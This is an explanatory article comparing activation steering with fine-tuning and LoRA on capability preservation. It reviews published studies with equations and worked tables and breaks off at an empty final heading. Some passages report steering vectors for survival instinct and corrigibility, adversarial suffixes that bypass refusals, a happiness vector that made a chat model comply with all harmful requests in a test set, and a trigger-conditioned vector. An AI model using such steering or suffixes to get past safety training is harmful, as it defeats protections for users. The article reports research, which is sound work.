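# Does steering a language model at inference time preserve its capabilities better than fine-tuning it?

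## The methods compared and the claim about them

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Those probabilities depend on two sets of numbers, the weights and the activations. The billions of weights are set during training and stay the same from one prompt to the next. The activations are intermediate results that the network computes afresh for each prompt. Developers who want to change how a trained model behaves have mostly fine-tuned it, which means training it further to change its weights. Since 2023, a second approach called activation steering has spread, which leaves the weights alone and edits the activations while the model runs.

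Fine-tuning a model on one task can make it worse at others. Many researchers credit steering with avoiding this because it leaves the weights unchanged. But the model's output also depends on its activations, which steering changes, so steering could still make the model worse at other tasks.

### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. For each token the model keeps a running vector, a list of numbers (1,600 of them in GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model that served in early steering work). Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. It starts as a plain encoding of the token. Each layer reads it, computes something from it and from the vectors of earlier tokens, and adds the result back. Leaving out the other tokens, layer $l$ does this:

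$$x_{l+1} = x_l + f_l(x_l)$$

After the last layer, the model turns the vector into probabilities for the next token. Because layers add to the residual stream instead of overwriting it, a vector added at layer 13 becomes part of the input to every later layer.

Steering also relies on the empirical finding that many high-level properties of a text, such as its sentiment or truthfulness, seem to correspond roughly to directions in this space. Where that holds, shifting the stream along one of these directions changes the corresponding property.

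### Five ways to change a model

Difference-of-means steering edits activations at the moment of use, and whoever runs the model can do it, provided they can reach its internals. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, gave the method its best-known form, contrastive activation addition (CAA). They began with a few hundred two-option questions for each behaviour, where one option shows the behaviour (flattering the user, say) and the other shows its opposite. They ran the model on each question twice, once with each answer letter appended, and recorded the residual stream at that letter in a chosen layer $L$. The steering vector $r$ is the average difference:

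$$r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[a_L(p_i, c_i^{+}) - a_L(p_i, c_i^{-})\right]$$

Here $p_i$ is a question, $c_i^{+}$ and $c_i^{-}$ are the two answer letters, and $a_L$ is the activation. Whatever the two runs share, such as the topic of the question, largely cancels. During use, the software adds the vector to the stream at every token after the user's prompt, multiplied by a steering strength $\alpha$:

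$$x_L' = x_L + \alpha r$$

A strength of zero changes nothing, a negative strength pushes the model toward the opposite behaviour, and the operator can choose a different strength for each request. Building a vector takes about five minutes on one graphics processor and requires no training. CAA applies the same push whatever the prompt, without accounting for how far the model already shows the behaviour. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) lists this among the method's major limitations. Learned steering also acts on activations, but it uses gradient descent to find the direction, or a more elaborate rule that replaces the direction.

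Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes the weights, before the model goes into use, and a developer with training hardware does it. The developer collects prompts $x$ with example responses $y$ and adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make those responses more probable, which means minimising

$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

one small step at a time. In full fine-tuning every weight may move. The change then applies to every prompt that anyone sends, whether or not it has anything to do with the examples.

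Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also changes the weights before release, but people compare pairs of responses instead of writing the right answer. The developer trains a second model to predict which response people will prefer, then trains the language model to write responses that the second model scores highly. Companies use RLHF to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. The loss of benchmark performance that can follow is called the alignment tax.

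LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, limits how the weights can change. It freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains an addition to it, built from two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, $B$ and $A$ together hold 65,536 numbers. A developer can run SFT or RLHF this way on far cheaper hardware, and can later remove the addition to restore the original model.

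Knowledge editing is meant to be narrower still. In the field's standard example, a developer who wants a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome computes a change to a few weight matrices that should alter only that fact. The developer makes the edit after training, typically in seconds or minutes, and it stays in the weights.

### Why "preserves capabilities" needs a second number

Each of these methods has a target effect, which is the size of the intended change in behaviour, and side effects, which are all the unintended changes, such as lost knowledge, weaker reasoning, clumsier text and weaker safety. Forgetting, the loss of something the model could do before, is the side effect specific to training. A steered model does not forget in this sense, because its old behaviour returns when the operator removes the vector. This reversibility is a real advantage, but users still experience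 any side effects while the vector is switched on.

Suppose a company wants its chatbot to flatter users less. A steering vector applied at zero strength changes neither the chatbot's exam score nor how often it flatters. At a small strength, steering reduces flattery from 60% of answers to 55% without lowering the exam score, while fine-tuning reduces it to 10% and lowers the score by two points. The steered chatbot scores higher, but the company has learned almost nothing about which method better preserves capabilities, because fine-tuning reduced flattery much more. If the company had stopped fine-tuning early, at 55%, the score might not have dropped either.

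The company needs a trade-off curve for each method that plots the side effect against the target effect as the method's strength varies. It can then compare the two methods at the same reduction in flattery. Read with this comparison in mind, the founding papers on steering give a rather different impression from their abstracts.

### How the claim took shape

Four papers published between June and December 2023 established steering as a practical tool, and each came with some assurance about capabilities.

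Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, called their method "minimally invasive". It changes the output of some attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens. For each head in LLaMA-7B, they trained a small classifier to tell true answers from false ones. They then chose the 48 heads with the most accurate classifiers and shifted each head's output in the direction from its average for false answers to its average for true ones. They tested the method on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions built around common misconceptions.

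They also fine-tuned the whole model on the same few questions, which makes this the most informative early comparison. The two methods produced similar gains, raising the share of truthful answers from 31.6% to 49.1% with steering and to 47.1% with fine-tuning. They then measured each changed model's KL divergence on ordinary web text, which is how far its next-token probabilities are from the original model's. It was 0.40 for steering and 0.01 for fine-tuning, so by this measure the steered model had drifted much further.

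That result has a major weakness, because during fine-tuning Li and colleagues alternated the question data with text from Open Web Text, the same collection on which they measured the drift. They report that the drift rose drastically without this text. A model can also drift without getting worse. The steered model's answers were more often both truthful and informative than the fine-tuned model's (43.5% against 36.1%), and steering raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from 35.7% to 40.2%. Li and colleagues suspect that the exam's format helped, because it resembles TruthfulQA. They give no MMLU score for the fine-tuned model.

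In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) built vectors from as little as one pair of prompts, such as "Love" minus "Hate", and reported control over topic and sentiment "while preserving performance on off-target tasks". To test this, they had the model complete 29,774 general-knowledge sentences with and without a vector for weddings. The correct word was about as likely to be among the model's top guesses in both cases. On its target topic, the vector had a strong effect, raising the share of completions with wedding words from about 2% to more than 90% at its best layer.

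But the headline results came from other vectors, and those made the text less fluent. In the paper's later revision, which adds models from 2024, steering film reviews from positive to negative with the model OPT raised the success rate from 17.5% to 43.2%. Disfluency, measured by how improbable the text is under a separate language model, rose from 8.95 to 24.2. Turner and colleagues say they did not examine reasoning. They also did not compare steering with fine-tuning, because they wanted to consider lighter-weight methods. When they contrast steering with fine-tuning's "known side-effects", they cite other people's work.

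*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) is the broadest of the four. It steers models for honesty, emotion and fairness, among other things, and makes a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome while still placing the Louvre in Paris. Its clearest capability check concerns memorised text. Subtracting a memorisation vector cut word-for-word completion of famous quotations from 89.3% to as little as 37.9%, while accuracy on the dates of historical events fell only from 97.2% to 96.2%. This is good but limited evidence that steering can have a large effect on its target with little loss of capability, because dates of well-known events are an easy test that could miss damage to harder tasks.

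A second experiment in the same paper had more mixed results. Zou and colleagues used a steering vector to make Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, more sensitive to harmful requests. On prompts with adversarial suffixes, strings of odd characters that get round a model's refusals, it refused 81% of harmful requests, up from 16%, and still followed 92% of harmless ones, down from 98%. On ordinary prompts, the model already refused 99% of harmful requests, so there was little room to improve, and steering lowered its compliance with harmless ones from 94% to 86%. A version that chose whether to add or subtract the vector for each input complied with 88%. Whether the vector was worth using therefore depended on the prompt. Some of the paper's other reassuring results, such as game-playing agents that sought less power and scored about as well, come from training LoRA adapters toward steered activations,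 so they are evidence about a kind of fine-tuning.

Later work cites the CAA paper most directly for the claim. The conference version, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), has the same title and lead author, under another surname, and its abstract says that CAA "minimally reduces capabilities". To check this, Panickssery and colleagues drew ten questions from each MMLU subject, reduced each to two answer options and recorded the average probability that Llama 2 13B Chat gave to the right one. Guessing would score 0.5. They reported the effect on behaviour separately, and comparing the two sets of figures shows how much each vector changed behaviour and how much it lowered the MMLU score.

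| Behaviour | Behaviour score at strength −1 / 0 / +1 | Two-option MMLU at strength −1 / 0 / +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.20 / 0.22 / 0.39 | 0.61 / 0.63 / 0.62 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 0.45 / 0.57 / 0.83 | 0.59 / 0.63 / 0.64 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 / 0.54 / 0.78 | 0.57 / 0.63 / 0.64 |
| Preference for immediate reward | 0.44 / 0.49 / 0.66 | 0.61 / 0.63 / 0.65 |
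| Survival instinct | 0.28 / 0.35 / 0.63 | 0.59 / 0.63 / 0.65 |
| Sycophancy (flattery) | 0.56 / 0.63 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.63 / 0.64 |
| Refusal | 0.56 / 0.78 / 0.86 | 0.64 / 0.63 / 0.59 |

The match is not exact, since the behaviour scores come from steering at layer 13 and the exam scores from layer 14. With 570 exam questions, differences of a point or two are probably noise. Even so, the pattern is awkward for the abstract. Corrigibility looks excellent: a gain of 0.26 in the behaviour and no loss on the exam. Adding the sycophancy vector also cost nothing on the exam, but it didn't make the model more sycophantic either. And subtracting the hallucination vector, which is what a developer would actually want to do, lowered hallucination by 0.12 and the exam score by 0.06. The unsteered model was only 0.13 above guessing to begin with, so nearly half of its margin went. (The score is a probability,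 so some of that may be lost confidence and not wrong answers.)

Panickssery and colleagues also compared CAA with fine-tuning on the same questions, using the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat. GPT-4 graded free-text answers for how strongly they showed each behaviour, on a scale up to 10. Steering at strength 1 raised the corrigibility score from 2.82 to 4.70, and fine-tuning raised it to 6.49. Fine-tuning produced the larger increase in five of the seven behaviours, with unoptimised training settings. Stronger steering might have narrowed the gap, but the researchers capped the strength because larger values degraded the text.

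Steering outperformed fine-tuning on sycophancy. Panickssery and colleagues attribute this to fine-tuning not generalizing from multiple-choice questions to free text, but that explanation is doubtful because the model they fine-tuned toward sycophancy scored only 44% on new multiple-choice questions of the same kind. The training seems to have failed even on multiple-choice questions.

The paper shows that CAA often lowers scores on a short MMLU test only slightly. But it reports no MMLU score for any fine-tuned model, so it cannot show that CAA lowers scores less than fine-tuning does.

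### The claim in 2026

By April 2026, the claim had become part of a general comparison of ways to adapt models. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) argue that steering belongs beside fine-tuning and prompting as an adaptation method. They rate each method on eight criteria: reliability, generalisation, specificity, compute efficiency, data efficiency, composability, usability and reversibility. The relevant criterion here is specificity, which they define as precision in what a method changes, with little or no loss of general capability. A plus means that researchers commonly demonstrate the quality, a minus that they systematically report a limitation or drawback, and a zero that the evidence is mixed or thin.

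| Method | Specificity | Generalisation | Grounds for the specificity rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning and RLHF | − | + | Global changes in behaviour, proneness to forgetting |
| LoRA | 0 | + | Adapts to whole tasks, without fine-grained control of behaviour |
| Difference-of-means steering | + | 0 | Small MMLU losses under CAA |
| Learned steering | + | + | Free choice of layers and token positions allows precise control |

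The right-hand column is the weakest part of the table. Its ratings measure different things, since fine-tuning gets a minus for lost capabilities, LoRA a zero for coarse control, and learned steering a plus for a feature of its design. For difference-of-means steering, Ostermann and colleagues cite MMLU losses of "only 2-4%" under CAA, but the CAA paper's own figures range from a two-point gain to a six-point loss. None of the ratings is based on comparing the methods' side effects when their target effects are equal, and knowledge editing gets no rating. The survey does call its ratings "indicative rather than definitive" and says that researchers have seldom compared steering with fine-tuning directly.

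A single plus or minus also covers several questions. "Capabilities" can mean benchmark scores, which measure whether the changed model still answers exam questions and solves problems as often as before. It can also mean fluency, which a multiple-choice exam barely tests because the model only has to pick a letter rather than write a coherent paragraph. The sentiment results from Turner and colleagues show that a vector can have its intended effect and still make the prose much worse.

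An intervention's target effect and side effects may both change on unfamiliar inputs. Developers build and tune it on one kind of text, often neat two-option questions, but users send whatever they like. The survey's zero for generalisation reflects mixed results of this sort for difference-of-means steering. Robustness is a separate matter, and concerns whether the new behaviour and the existing safety training hold up when somebody tries to break them or an unrelated intervention interferes. Zou and colleagues found that Llama 2 Chat normally complied with none of a set of harmful requests, but complied with all of them once they had added a vector for happiness.

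## Steering and fine-tuning as changes to the same computation

Steering edits activations and fine-tuning edits weights, but a layer's weights affect the model's answer only through the activations they produce. Within a single layer, both methods therefore add something to the output. They differ in how the added part depends on the input, and differences in side effects are more likely to come from this than from the fact that steering leaves the weights frozen.

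### One formula for three methods

Much of a transformer consists of linear layers. A linear layer multiplies its input vector $h$ by a weight matrix $W$ and adds a fixed vector $b$, called the bias:

$$h_{\text{out}} = Wh + b$$

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, rewrite fine-tuning, LoRA and steering as changes to this formula. Fine-tuning changes the matrix by $\Delta W$, so it adds $(\Delta W)h$ to the output, and it may change the bias as well. LoRA adds $BAh$. A steering vector $v$ at strength $m$ adds $mv$, a term in which $h$ does not appear at all. Since the bias is also a constant that the layer adds to every input, steering amounts to a change of bias:

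$$h_{\text{out}} = Wh + (b + mv)$$

The three methods need very different amounts of storage. In the table, $d_{\text{in}}$ and $d_{\text{out}}$ are the lengths of the layer's input and output vectors, and $r$ is the LoRA rank. The last column uses 4,096 for both lengths and 8 for the rank.

| Method | Adds to the output | Parameters | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | $(\Delta W)h + \Delta b$ | $d_{\text{in}}d_{\text{out}} + d_{\text{out}}$ | 16,781,312 |
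| LoRA | $BAh$ | $r(d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}})$ | 65,536 |
| Steering vector | $mv$ | $d_{\text{out}}$ | 4,096 |

A vector's small size limits what it can express but not how much harm it can do, because an operator can multiply its 4,096 numbers by any strength. A developer can scale a weight change $BA$ by a multiplier $m$ in the same way. Xu and colleagues found that increasing the strength eventually made the text less coherent under all three methods.

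### A worked example

For example, in a layer whose activations have two numbers, the steering vector could be $v = (0.5, 0)$ at strength 1, and a rank-1 LoRA could have $B = (0.5, 0)$ as a column and $A = (1, 0)$ as a row. Multiplying the input by $A$ gives its first number, and multiplying that number by $B$ gives the vector that the LoRA adds to the layer's output.

| Input $h$ | Steering adds | LoRA adds |
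|---|---|---|
| $(1, 2)$ | $(0.5, 0)$ | $(0.5, 0)$ |
| $(3, -1)$ | $(0.5, 0)$ | $(1.5, 0)$ |
| $(0, 2)$ | $(0.5, 0)$ | $(0, 0)$ |

Suppose the first number measures how strongly the user is asking for praise, and the developer wants to change how the model responds to that. The third input might be an arithmetic problem. Steering shifts it by the same amount as the other inputs, while the LoRA does not change it. A developer who tested only on inputs like the first would see no difference between the two methods.

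So a trained weight change can learn to leave irrelevant inputs unchanged, but whether it does depends on the training data. If the developer trains only on requests for praise, $A$ can end up as $(1, 0.5)$, and then the LoRA adds $(0.5, 0)$ to the arithmetic problem too. A LoRA can even imitate a steering vector. If some coordinate of $h$ is about the same for every token and $A$ uses only that coordinate, the LoRA adds about the same vector to every token.

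Something close to this happens in practice. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, fine-tuned the open model Gemma 3 12B on narrow tasks, such as always choosing the risky option in invented scenarios, with a LoRA in a single layer. They then recorded what the LoRA added at 20 tokens of a training example and at 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all 40 additions lay along one line. Their measure ignores length and sign, so it cannot tell whether the push was weaker on the naval history. But on most of the tasks, constant vectors that they trained from scratch did as well as the LoRAs or better. (For some tasks they added the vector only at chosen tokens, which puts back by hand some of the selectivity that a constant lacks.)

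The example also covers only one layer, and adding a constant vector there need not have a constant effect on the answer. Wang and colleagues trained a vector to make Gemma choose the risky option only when a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt. They added the same vector every time, yet the model made the right choice on nearly all new prompts of the same kind. They tentatively suggest that the vector changed what later attention layers responded to, so it affected the choice only when the trigger was present. The vector can therefore have little effect on later layers when the input is irrelevant, but later layers can also amplify it, and we can't tell from the formula alone which will happen.

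### Equivalence for small changes

Steering does not have to use a constant. A developer can train a rule that computes a different push for each input, and the gap between steering and fine-tuning then narrows considerably. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, worked out how far it narrows. They looked at the feed-forward block, the part of each transformer layer that processes every token separately. In its plainest form the block applies a matrix, then a nonlinear function $\phi$, then a second matrix:

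$$y = W_2\,\phi(W_1 h)$$

One can nudge the input $h$ by a small amount $\Delta h$, which is steering, or nudge the two matrices, which is fine-tuning. Keeping only the terms proportional to the nudge gives

$$\Delta y_{\text{steer}} \approx W_2 D W_1\,\Delta h$$

$$\Delta y_{\text{fine-tune}} \approx W_2 D\,(\Delta W_1)h + (\Delta W_2)\,\phi(W_1 h)$$

where $D$ holds the slopes of $\phi$ at the current input. Steering reproduces the effect of changing $W_1$ whenever $W_1\Delta h = (\Delta W_1)h$. The right-hand side varies with $h$, so a fixed $\Delta h$ that fits one input will generally miss on others.

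The change to $W_2$ is harder to copy because steering at the block's input can move the output only in directions that the existing $W_2$ can produce, while fine-tuning may add new ones. In *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning*, an earlier account of the work, Adila and Cooper add that the match would have to hold for every token, and they judge a full match by steering at this position very hard, if not impossible.

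Steering further along gets round the problem. Adila and colleagues apply it to the residual stream after the block's output has joined it, because the feed-forward output made up only 40% to 70% of the total magnitude at that point in the model they examined. At every layer they train a rule of the form

$$h' = h + PQh$$

where $Q$ squeezes the activation down to a few numbers and $P$ expands them again. They also tried a nonlinear version, which made little difference. The model's own weights stay frozen, so this counts as steering, but $PQh$ has the same shape as LoRA's $BAh$. In the worked example it belongs in the right-hand column.

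In the paper's main result, this method came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning on average, while training about 0.04% as many parameters. The tests used models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on six tasks covering reading, common sense, mathematics and nested list operations. LoRA, with roughly ten times as many parameters as the steering rule, fell about 2 points short of full fine-tuning on the two smallest models and slightly exceeded it on the two larger ones.

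Constant vectors trained at the same places did worse, averaging 1.7 to 4.7 points below full fine-tuning. Replacing each vector with a rank-1 rule, the smallest possible input-dependent one, cut the shortfall on three of the four models (from 4.7 points to 1.5 on Gemma 3 1B) and slightly increased it on the fourth. So the result that learned steering nearly equals fine-tuning does not carry over to CAA, which adds a constant, untrained vector.

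### What each method can express

Even an input-dependent rule cannot do everything that fine-tuning can, and the reverse is also true. Proposition 4.1 in the paper by Adila and colleagues concerns a block that outputs $x + W_2F(x)$, where $x$ is the residual stream and $F(x)$ is the output of the block's nonlinear step. Fine-tuning $W_2$ changes the weight on $F(x)$ but leaves $x$ unchanged. Linear steering after the sum acts on the combined output, so it cannot treat the two terms differently.

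In their two-dimensional illustration, $x$ and $F(x)$ both lie along the first axis and the original block outputs $(x + F(x),\ 0)$. The two methods can turn this into

$$\text{fine-tuning: } \big(x + \alpha_1F(x),\ \alpha_2F(x)\big)$$

$$\text{steering: } \big(\beta_1(x + F(x)),\ \beta_2(x + F(x))\big)$$

They chose $F$ to be the function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. This choice matters for side effects, as a numerical example shows. Suppose the developer wants to raise the first output from 4 to 6 when $x = 2$ without changing any output when $x = -2$.

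| Intervention | Output at $x = 2$ | Output at $x = -2$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | −2 |
| Fine-tuning that doubles $F(x)$ | 6 | −2 |
| Steering that multiplies the sum by 1.5 | 6 | −3 |
| A constant vector that adds 2 | 6 | 0 |

All three interventions have the same target effect, but in this example fine-tuning has no side effect, the steering rule has some, and the constant vector has the most. If the developer instead wants to halve the output at $x = -2$, this kind of fine-tuning cannot do it, because $F(x)$ is zero there, so reweighting it has no effect. Steering can halve that output, but it also halves the output at $x = 2$. By training weights and activations together, the developer can weight $x$ and $F(x)$ separately.

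In a real model with thousands of dimensions, $x$ and $F(x)$ may point in different directions, and steering could then separate them, though Adila and colleagues expect this to require large coefficients. The restriction on fine-tuning would also no longer apply if changing the weights inside $F$ could make $F$ reproduce $x$. The proposition proves that the two methods can produce different functions, but it gives no reason to think that the functions steering can produce do less damage.

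The equivalence neglects terms that grow with the square of the change, so doubling the change roughly quadruples the error. Adila and colleagues warn that the equivalence may fail when changes are large. Their accuracy figures measure target effects, on the tasks they trained on. They largely do not examine broader side effects, such as behaviour on unfamiliar data.

A steered model and a fine-tuned model can be equally accurate and still assign different output probabilities. In their earlier account, Adila and Cooper took the exact difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original's, which gives a perfect match when added back. When they replaced this difference with the best linear prediction of it, the steered model's output probabilities were about as far from the fine-tuned model's as those of ReFT, an existing learned steering method, and often further.

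### Turning a LoRA into a vector

In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) use the small-change approximation in the opposite direction, to derive a steering vector from a trained LoRA. They multiply the LoRA by a strength $s$ and calculate how fast a layer's activation starts to change as $s$ rises from zero. This rate depends on the input, so they use its average over many prompts as the steering vector. The procedure loses information because the activation's true response to $s$ is curved and because averaging discards the variation between prompts.

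They tested it on three writing styles, training LoRAs that made small models answer in bullet points, in archaic language or through laboured analogies. Merged LoRAs, applied at all layers, produced the requested style 79.9% of the time. The best constant vectors, applied at one layer, produced it 46.4% of the time, well above CAA's 27.4%. Some of the gap between the LoRAs and the constant vectors must come from applying the vectors at only one layer.

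The losses were uneven. The score for bullet points fell from 94.4% to 65.9%, and the score for analogies fell from 74.8% to 19.8%. An analogy has to fit the question in a way that a bullet point does not, so it plausibly needs more of the information lost in the averaging. The vectors' success with analogies ranged from 42% on one model to under 1% on another. These scores measure only how often the style appeared, and a vector with less than two-thirds of the LoRA's target effect would be expected to disturb the model less anyway.

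### Reinforcement learning and new knowledge

Constant vectors are much better at copying reinforcement learning, at least in image and video generation. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) studied eight diffusion transformers, which turn random noise into a picture or clip over many steps. Other groups had already trained each model with reinforcement learning, using a reward such as a score for human preference or for correctly spelling requested words in the image.

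Meral and colleagues froze the original version of each model and added learned vectors to its layers. They trained the vectors until the steered model's predictions matched those of the version trained by reinforcement learning. The vectors differ between layers and between early and late steps, but are the same for every prompt. For one image model, the vectors have 0.29 million parameters, compared with 18.8 million in the LoRA they were trained to match.

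The vectors recovered 90.0% to 96.3% of the reward gain on six image models, and 89.8% and 111.9% on two video models. A share above 100% is possible because the vectors were trained to copy the model's predictions, without using the reward. Averaging the activation changes, the counterpart of difference-of-means steering, recovered only 12.2% to 79.0% on the image models. Vectors trained directly by reinforcement learning on two rewards produced slightly larger gains than changing the weights did.

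A constant can help a model spell whatever words the prompt contains because the frozen layers do the prompt-specific computation. Attention mixes the constant with the representation of the prompt, so the same constant has different effects for different prompts. When Meral and colleagues gave the image part of the model the text representation it would have received without steering, only 20.5% of the spelling gain remained.

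The side effects bear more directly on whether steering preserves capabilities. Reinforcement learning on human preference had made one model's images less colourful and more alike. The fine-tuned model kept 55.0% of the original's colour variation and 51.7% of the variety among images for the same prompt. The steered model kept 54.2% and 52.2%, with 90.8% of the reward gain. Freezing the weights therefore preserved almost no additional variation at nearly the same target effect. This is partly due to the experiment's design, since the researchers trained the steering vectors to imitate the fine-tuned model, including its faults. Training the vectors directly on the reward would be a cleaner test.

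Supervised fine-tuning was harder to copy with constant vectors. Meral and colleagues used DreamBooth, which trains an image generator to depict a new person or object from a few pictures. For six invented people, constant vectors recovered 68% to 83% of the gain in likeness, while a LoRA with the same number of parameters recovered 81% to 91%. For a toy cat, the vectors reproduced the general look but not the painted face.

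Meral and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning mostly steers a model toward things it can already do. A new face is information that the frozen weights do not contain, and a few constants can store little of it. Language models show a similar pattern on mathematics. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors on maths problems, and the vectors performed almost as well as full fine-tuning for nearly every combination of model and dataset. LoRA usually closed the remaining gap.

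A method that only redirects a model's existing abilities may still fail to preserve them. In the colour and variety figures, redirection alone was enough to suppress things the original model did well.

### What frozen weights guarantee

Switching off a steering vector restores the original model exactly, and so does detaching a LoRA. The most common argument for steering, that a model's knowledge sits in its weights and survives because steering doesn't change them, therefore also applies to a detachable LoRA. Ostermann and colleagues rate both methods as reversible, and only full fine-tuning and RLHF as irreversible. But a developer can undo those too by keeping a copy of the old weights. Steering's practical advantage over keeping a copy is large but limited to storage and convenience. A vector of 4,096 numbers takes about 8 kilobytes, whereas a copy of a model with 8 billion parameters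 takes about 16 gigabytes, both at 16 bits per number.

Freezing the weights does not in itself protect a model's abilities while steering is on. Suppose the software adds $mv$ to a layer's output at every token. A developer could instead replace the layer's bias $b$ with $b + mv$ and release the result as a fine-tuned model. Its weights have changed, but it computes the same function as the steered model, so apart from rounding, its answers are identical, including every mistake.

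Ostermann and colleagues write that steering preserves knowledge "insofar as" it avoids broadly affecting general capabilities. They list unintended effects on other behaviours among steering's open problems. These effects arise because a model's activations often encode several concepts in overlapping directions.

An operator can limit harm by turning off a reversible change when it isn't needed. A company could switch on a steering vector against flattery when users ask for feedback on their writing and leave it off when they ask for a calculation. It could do the same with a detachable LoRA. But if a user asks for feedback on an essay full of calculations, the vector that reduces flattery in the feedback also acts on the arithmetic.

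## Why stronger steering costs capability

A steering vector meant to reduce flattery may leave a model's arithmetic intact at low strength, but at high enough strength even its grammar breaks down. One explanation is that a large push moves activations outside the range that later layers were trained on. Another is that even a moderate push moves them along directions that other behaviours also use. Fine-tuning also changes activations, by changing the weights, so it may cause either kind of damage too.

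### The region of ordinary activations

On ordinary text, the values of a 4,096-number residual stream seem to cluster in a small part of the 4,096-dimensional space, and the later layers have been trained only on that part. Xu and colleagues call this region the activation manifold (a manifold is a possibly curved surface inside a larger space) and base their explanation of steering damage on it. A small push leaves an activation inside the region or just outside it, but a large push in a straight line tends to move it farther away. The later layers must then compute word probabilities from an input unlike any in their training.

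They make this precise with two assumptions. The first is that each layer has a low-dimensional set $\mathcal{M}$ such that, on inputs the model handles reliably, the activation $h$ almost always lies close to it:

$$\Pr\left[d(h, \mathcal{M}) \le \epsilon\right] \ge 1 - \delta$$

Here $d$ is distance, and $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are small numbers. The second assumption is that every activation has a validity between 0 and 1 that never rises with distance from $\mathcal{M}$. Validity measures how well the rest of the model can decode the activation, and $D(m)$ is the average validity at steering strength $m$. Xu and colleagues assume that $D$ falls as steering gets stronger in either direction, and that this fall causes most of the lost capability.

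The assumptions don't supply a formula for $D$, so Xu and colleagues picked a convenient one, a smooth hump with long tails. For positive strengths it is

$$D(m) = \left(1 + \frac{(m - m_+)^2}{L_+}\right)^{-p_+}$$

The number $m_+$ is the strength at which the pushed activation meets the region, $L_+$ sets how far the strength can move from $m_+$ before validity drops, and $p_+$ sets how steeply it drops. Negative strengths have their own three parameters because models often respond more readily to a push in one direction than in the other.

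### Preference and utility

To test the account, Xu and colleagues needed one measure of the target effect and another of the side effect. They give each prompt a pair of reference answers. If the prompt asks for a short restaurant review, one answer praises the food and the other complains about it. The losses $\mathcal{L}_p$ and $\mathcal{L}_n$ are minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the positive and the negative answer, so a likely answer has a low loss. Preference log-odds compare the two answers:

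$$\text{preference} = \mathcal{L}_n - \mathcal{L}_p$$

Utility log-odds compare $S$, the chance of writing either answer, with the chance of writing anything else:

$$\text{utility} = \log\frac{S}{1 - S}, \qquad \text{where } S = e^{-\mathcal{L}_n} + e^{-\mathcal{L}_p}$$

Some invented losses show how the two can come apart.

| Steering | $\mathcal{L}_p$ | $\mathcal{L}_n$ | Chance of praise | Chance of complaint | Preference | Utility |
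|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | 5.0% | 13.5% | −1 | −1.5 |
| Moderate | 2.2 | 3.2 | 11.1% | 4.1% | +1 | −1.7 |
| Strong | 5 | 7 | 0.7% | 0.1% | +2 | −4.9 |

Moderate steering reverses the model's preference between the two reviews, and the chance that it writes either one falls only from 18.5% to 15.2%. Under strong steering, the model favours praise by about seven to one, but it hardly ever writes either review.

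### What the curves assume and what the data fix

With $D$ in hand, Xu and colleagues model the two measures as

$$\text{preference}(m) = (\alpha m + \beta)\,D(m) + b$$

$$\text{utility}(m) = \beta_u\,D(m) + b_u$$

where each equation has its own version of $D$. The term $\alpha m$ is the intended push. It appears in the first equation only, so in this model steering can reduce utility only by reducing validity. The next table uses invented values ($m_+ = 0$, $L_+ = 4$, $p_+ = 1$, $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = -1$, $b = 0$, $\beta_u = 4$ and $b_u = -5.5$).

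| Strength $m$ | Validity $D$ | Preference | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.0 | −2.3 |
| 2 | 0.50 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| 4 | 0.20 | +0.6 | −4.7 |
| 10 | 0.04 | +0.3 | −5.3 |

The first unit of steering strength raises the preference score by a full point. Increasing the strength from 2 to 4 raises preference by another tenth of a point but lowers the utility score by more than a point, and beyond 4 both scores fall.

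Xu and colleagues assume that the region exists, that distance from it lowers validity, that $D$ has this particular shape, and that the push has no direct effect on utility. They fit only the constants to data. The fitted curves account for more than 95% of the variation in most settings. But each curve has eight or nine adjustable constants, which is enough to fit most smooth, hump-shaped curves, and the fitting uses only the log-odds and the strength, without any measured distance from the region. The good fit is therefore much stronger evidence for the shape of the curves than for the explanation behind them.

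A harder test is to fit the curves on one set of prompts and predict results on another. For steering vectors, the utility curves passed this test in 17 of 18 cases, with an $R^2$ (the share of variation that the prediction accounts for) of at least 0.96. For weight updates in Qwen, they often failed, and on one dataset $R^2$ fell to −3.07, much worse than predicting the average every time. That dataset had only eight test prompts per concept, so noise may partly explain the low value.

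### The strength sweep

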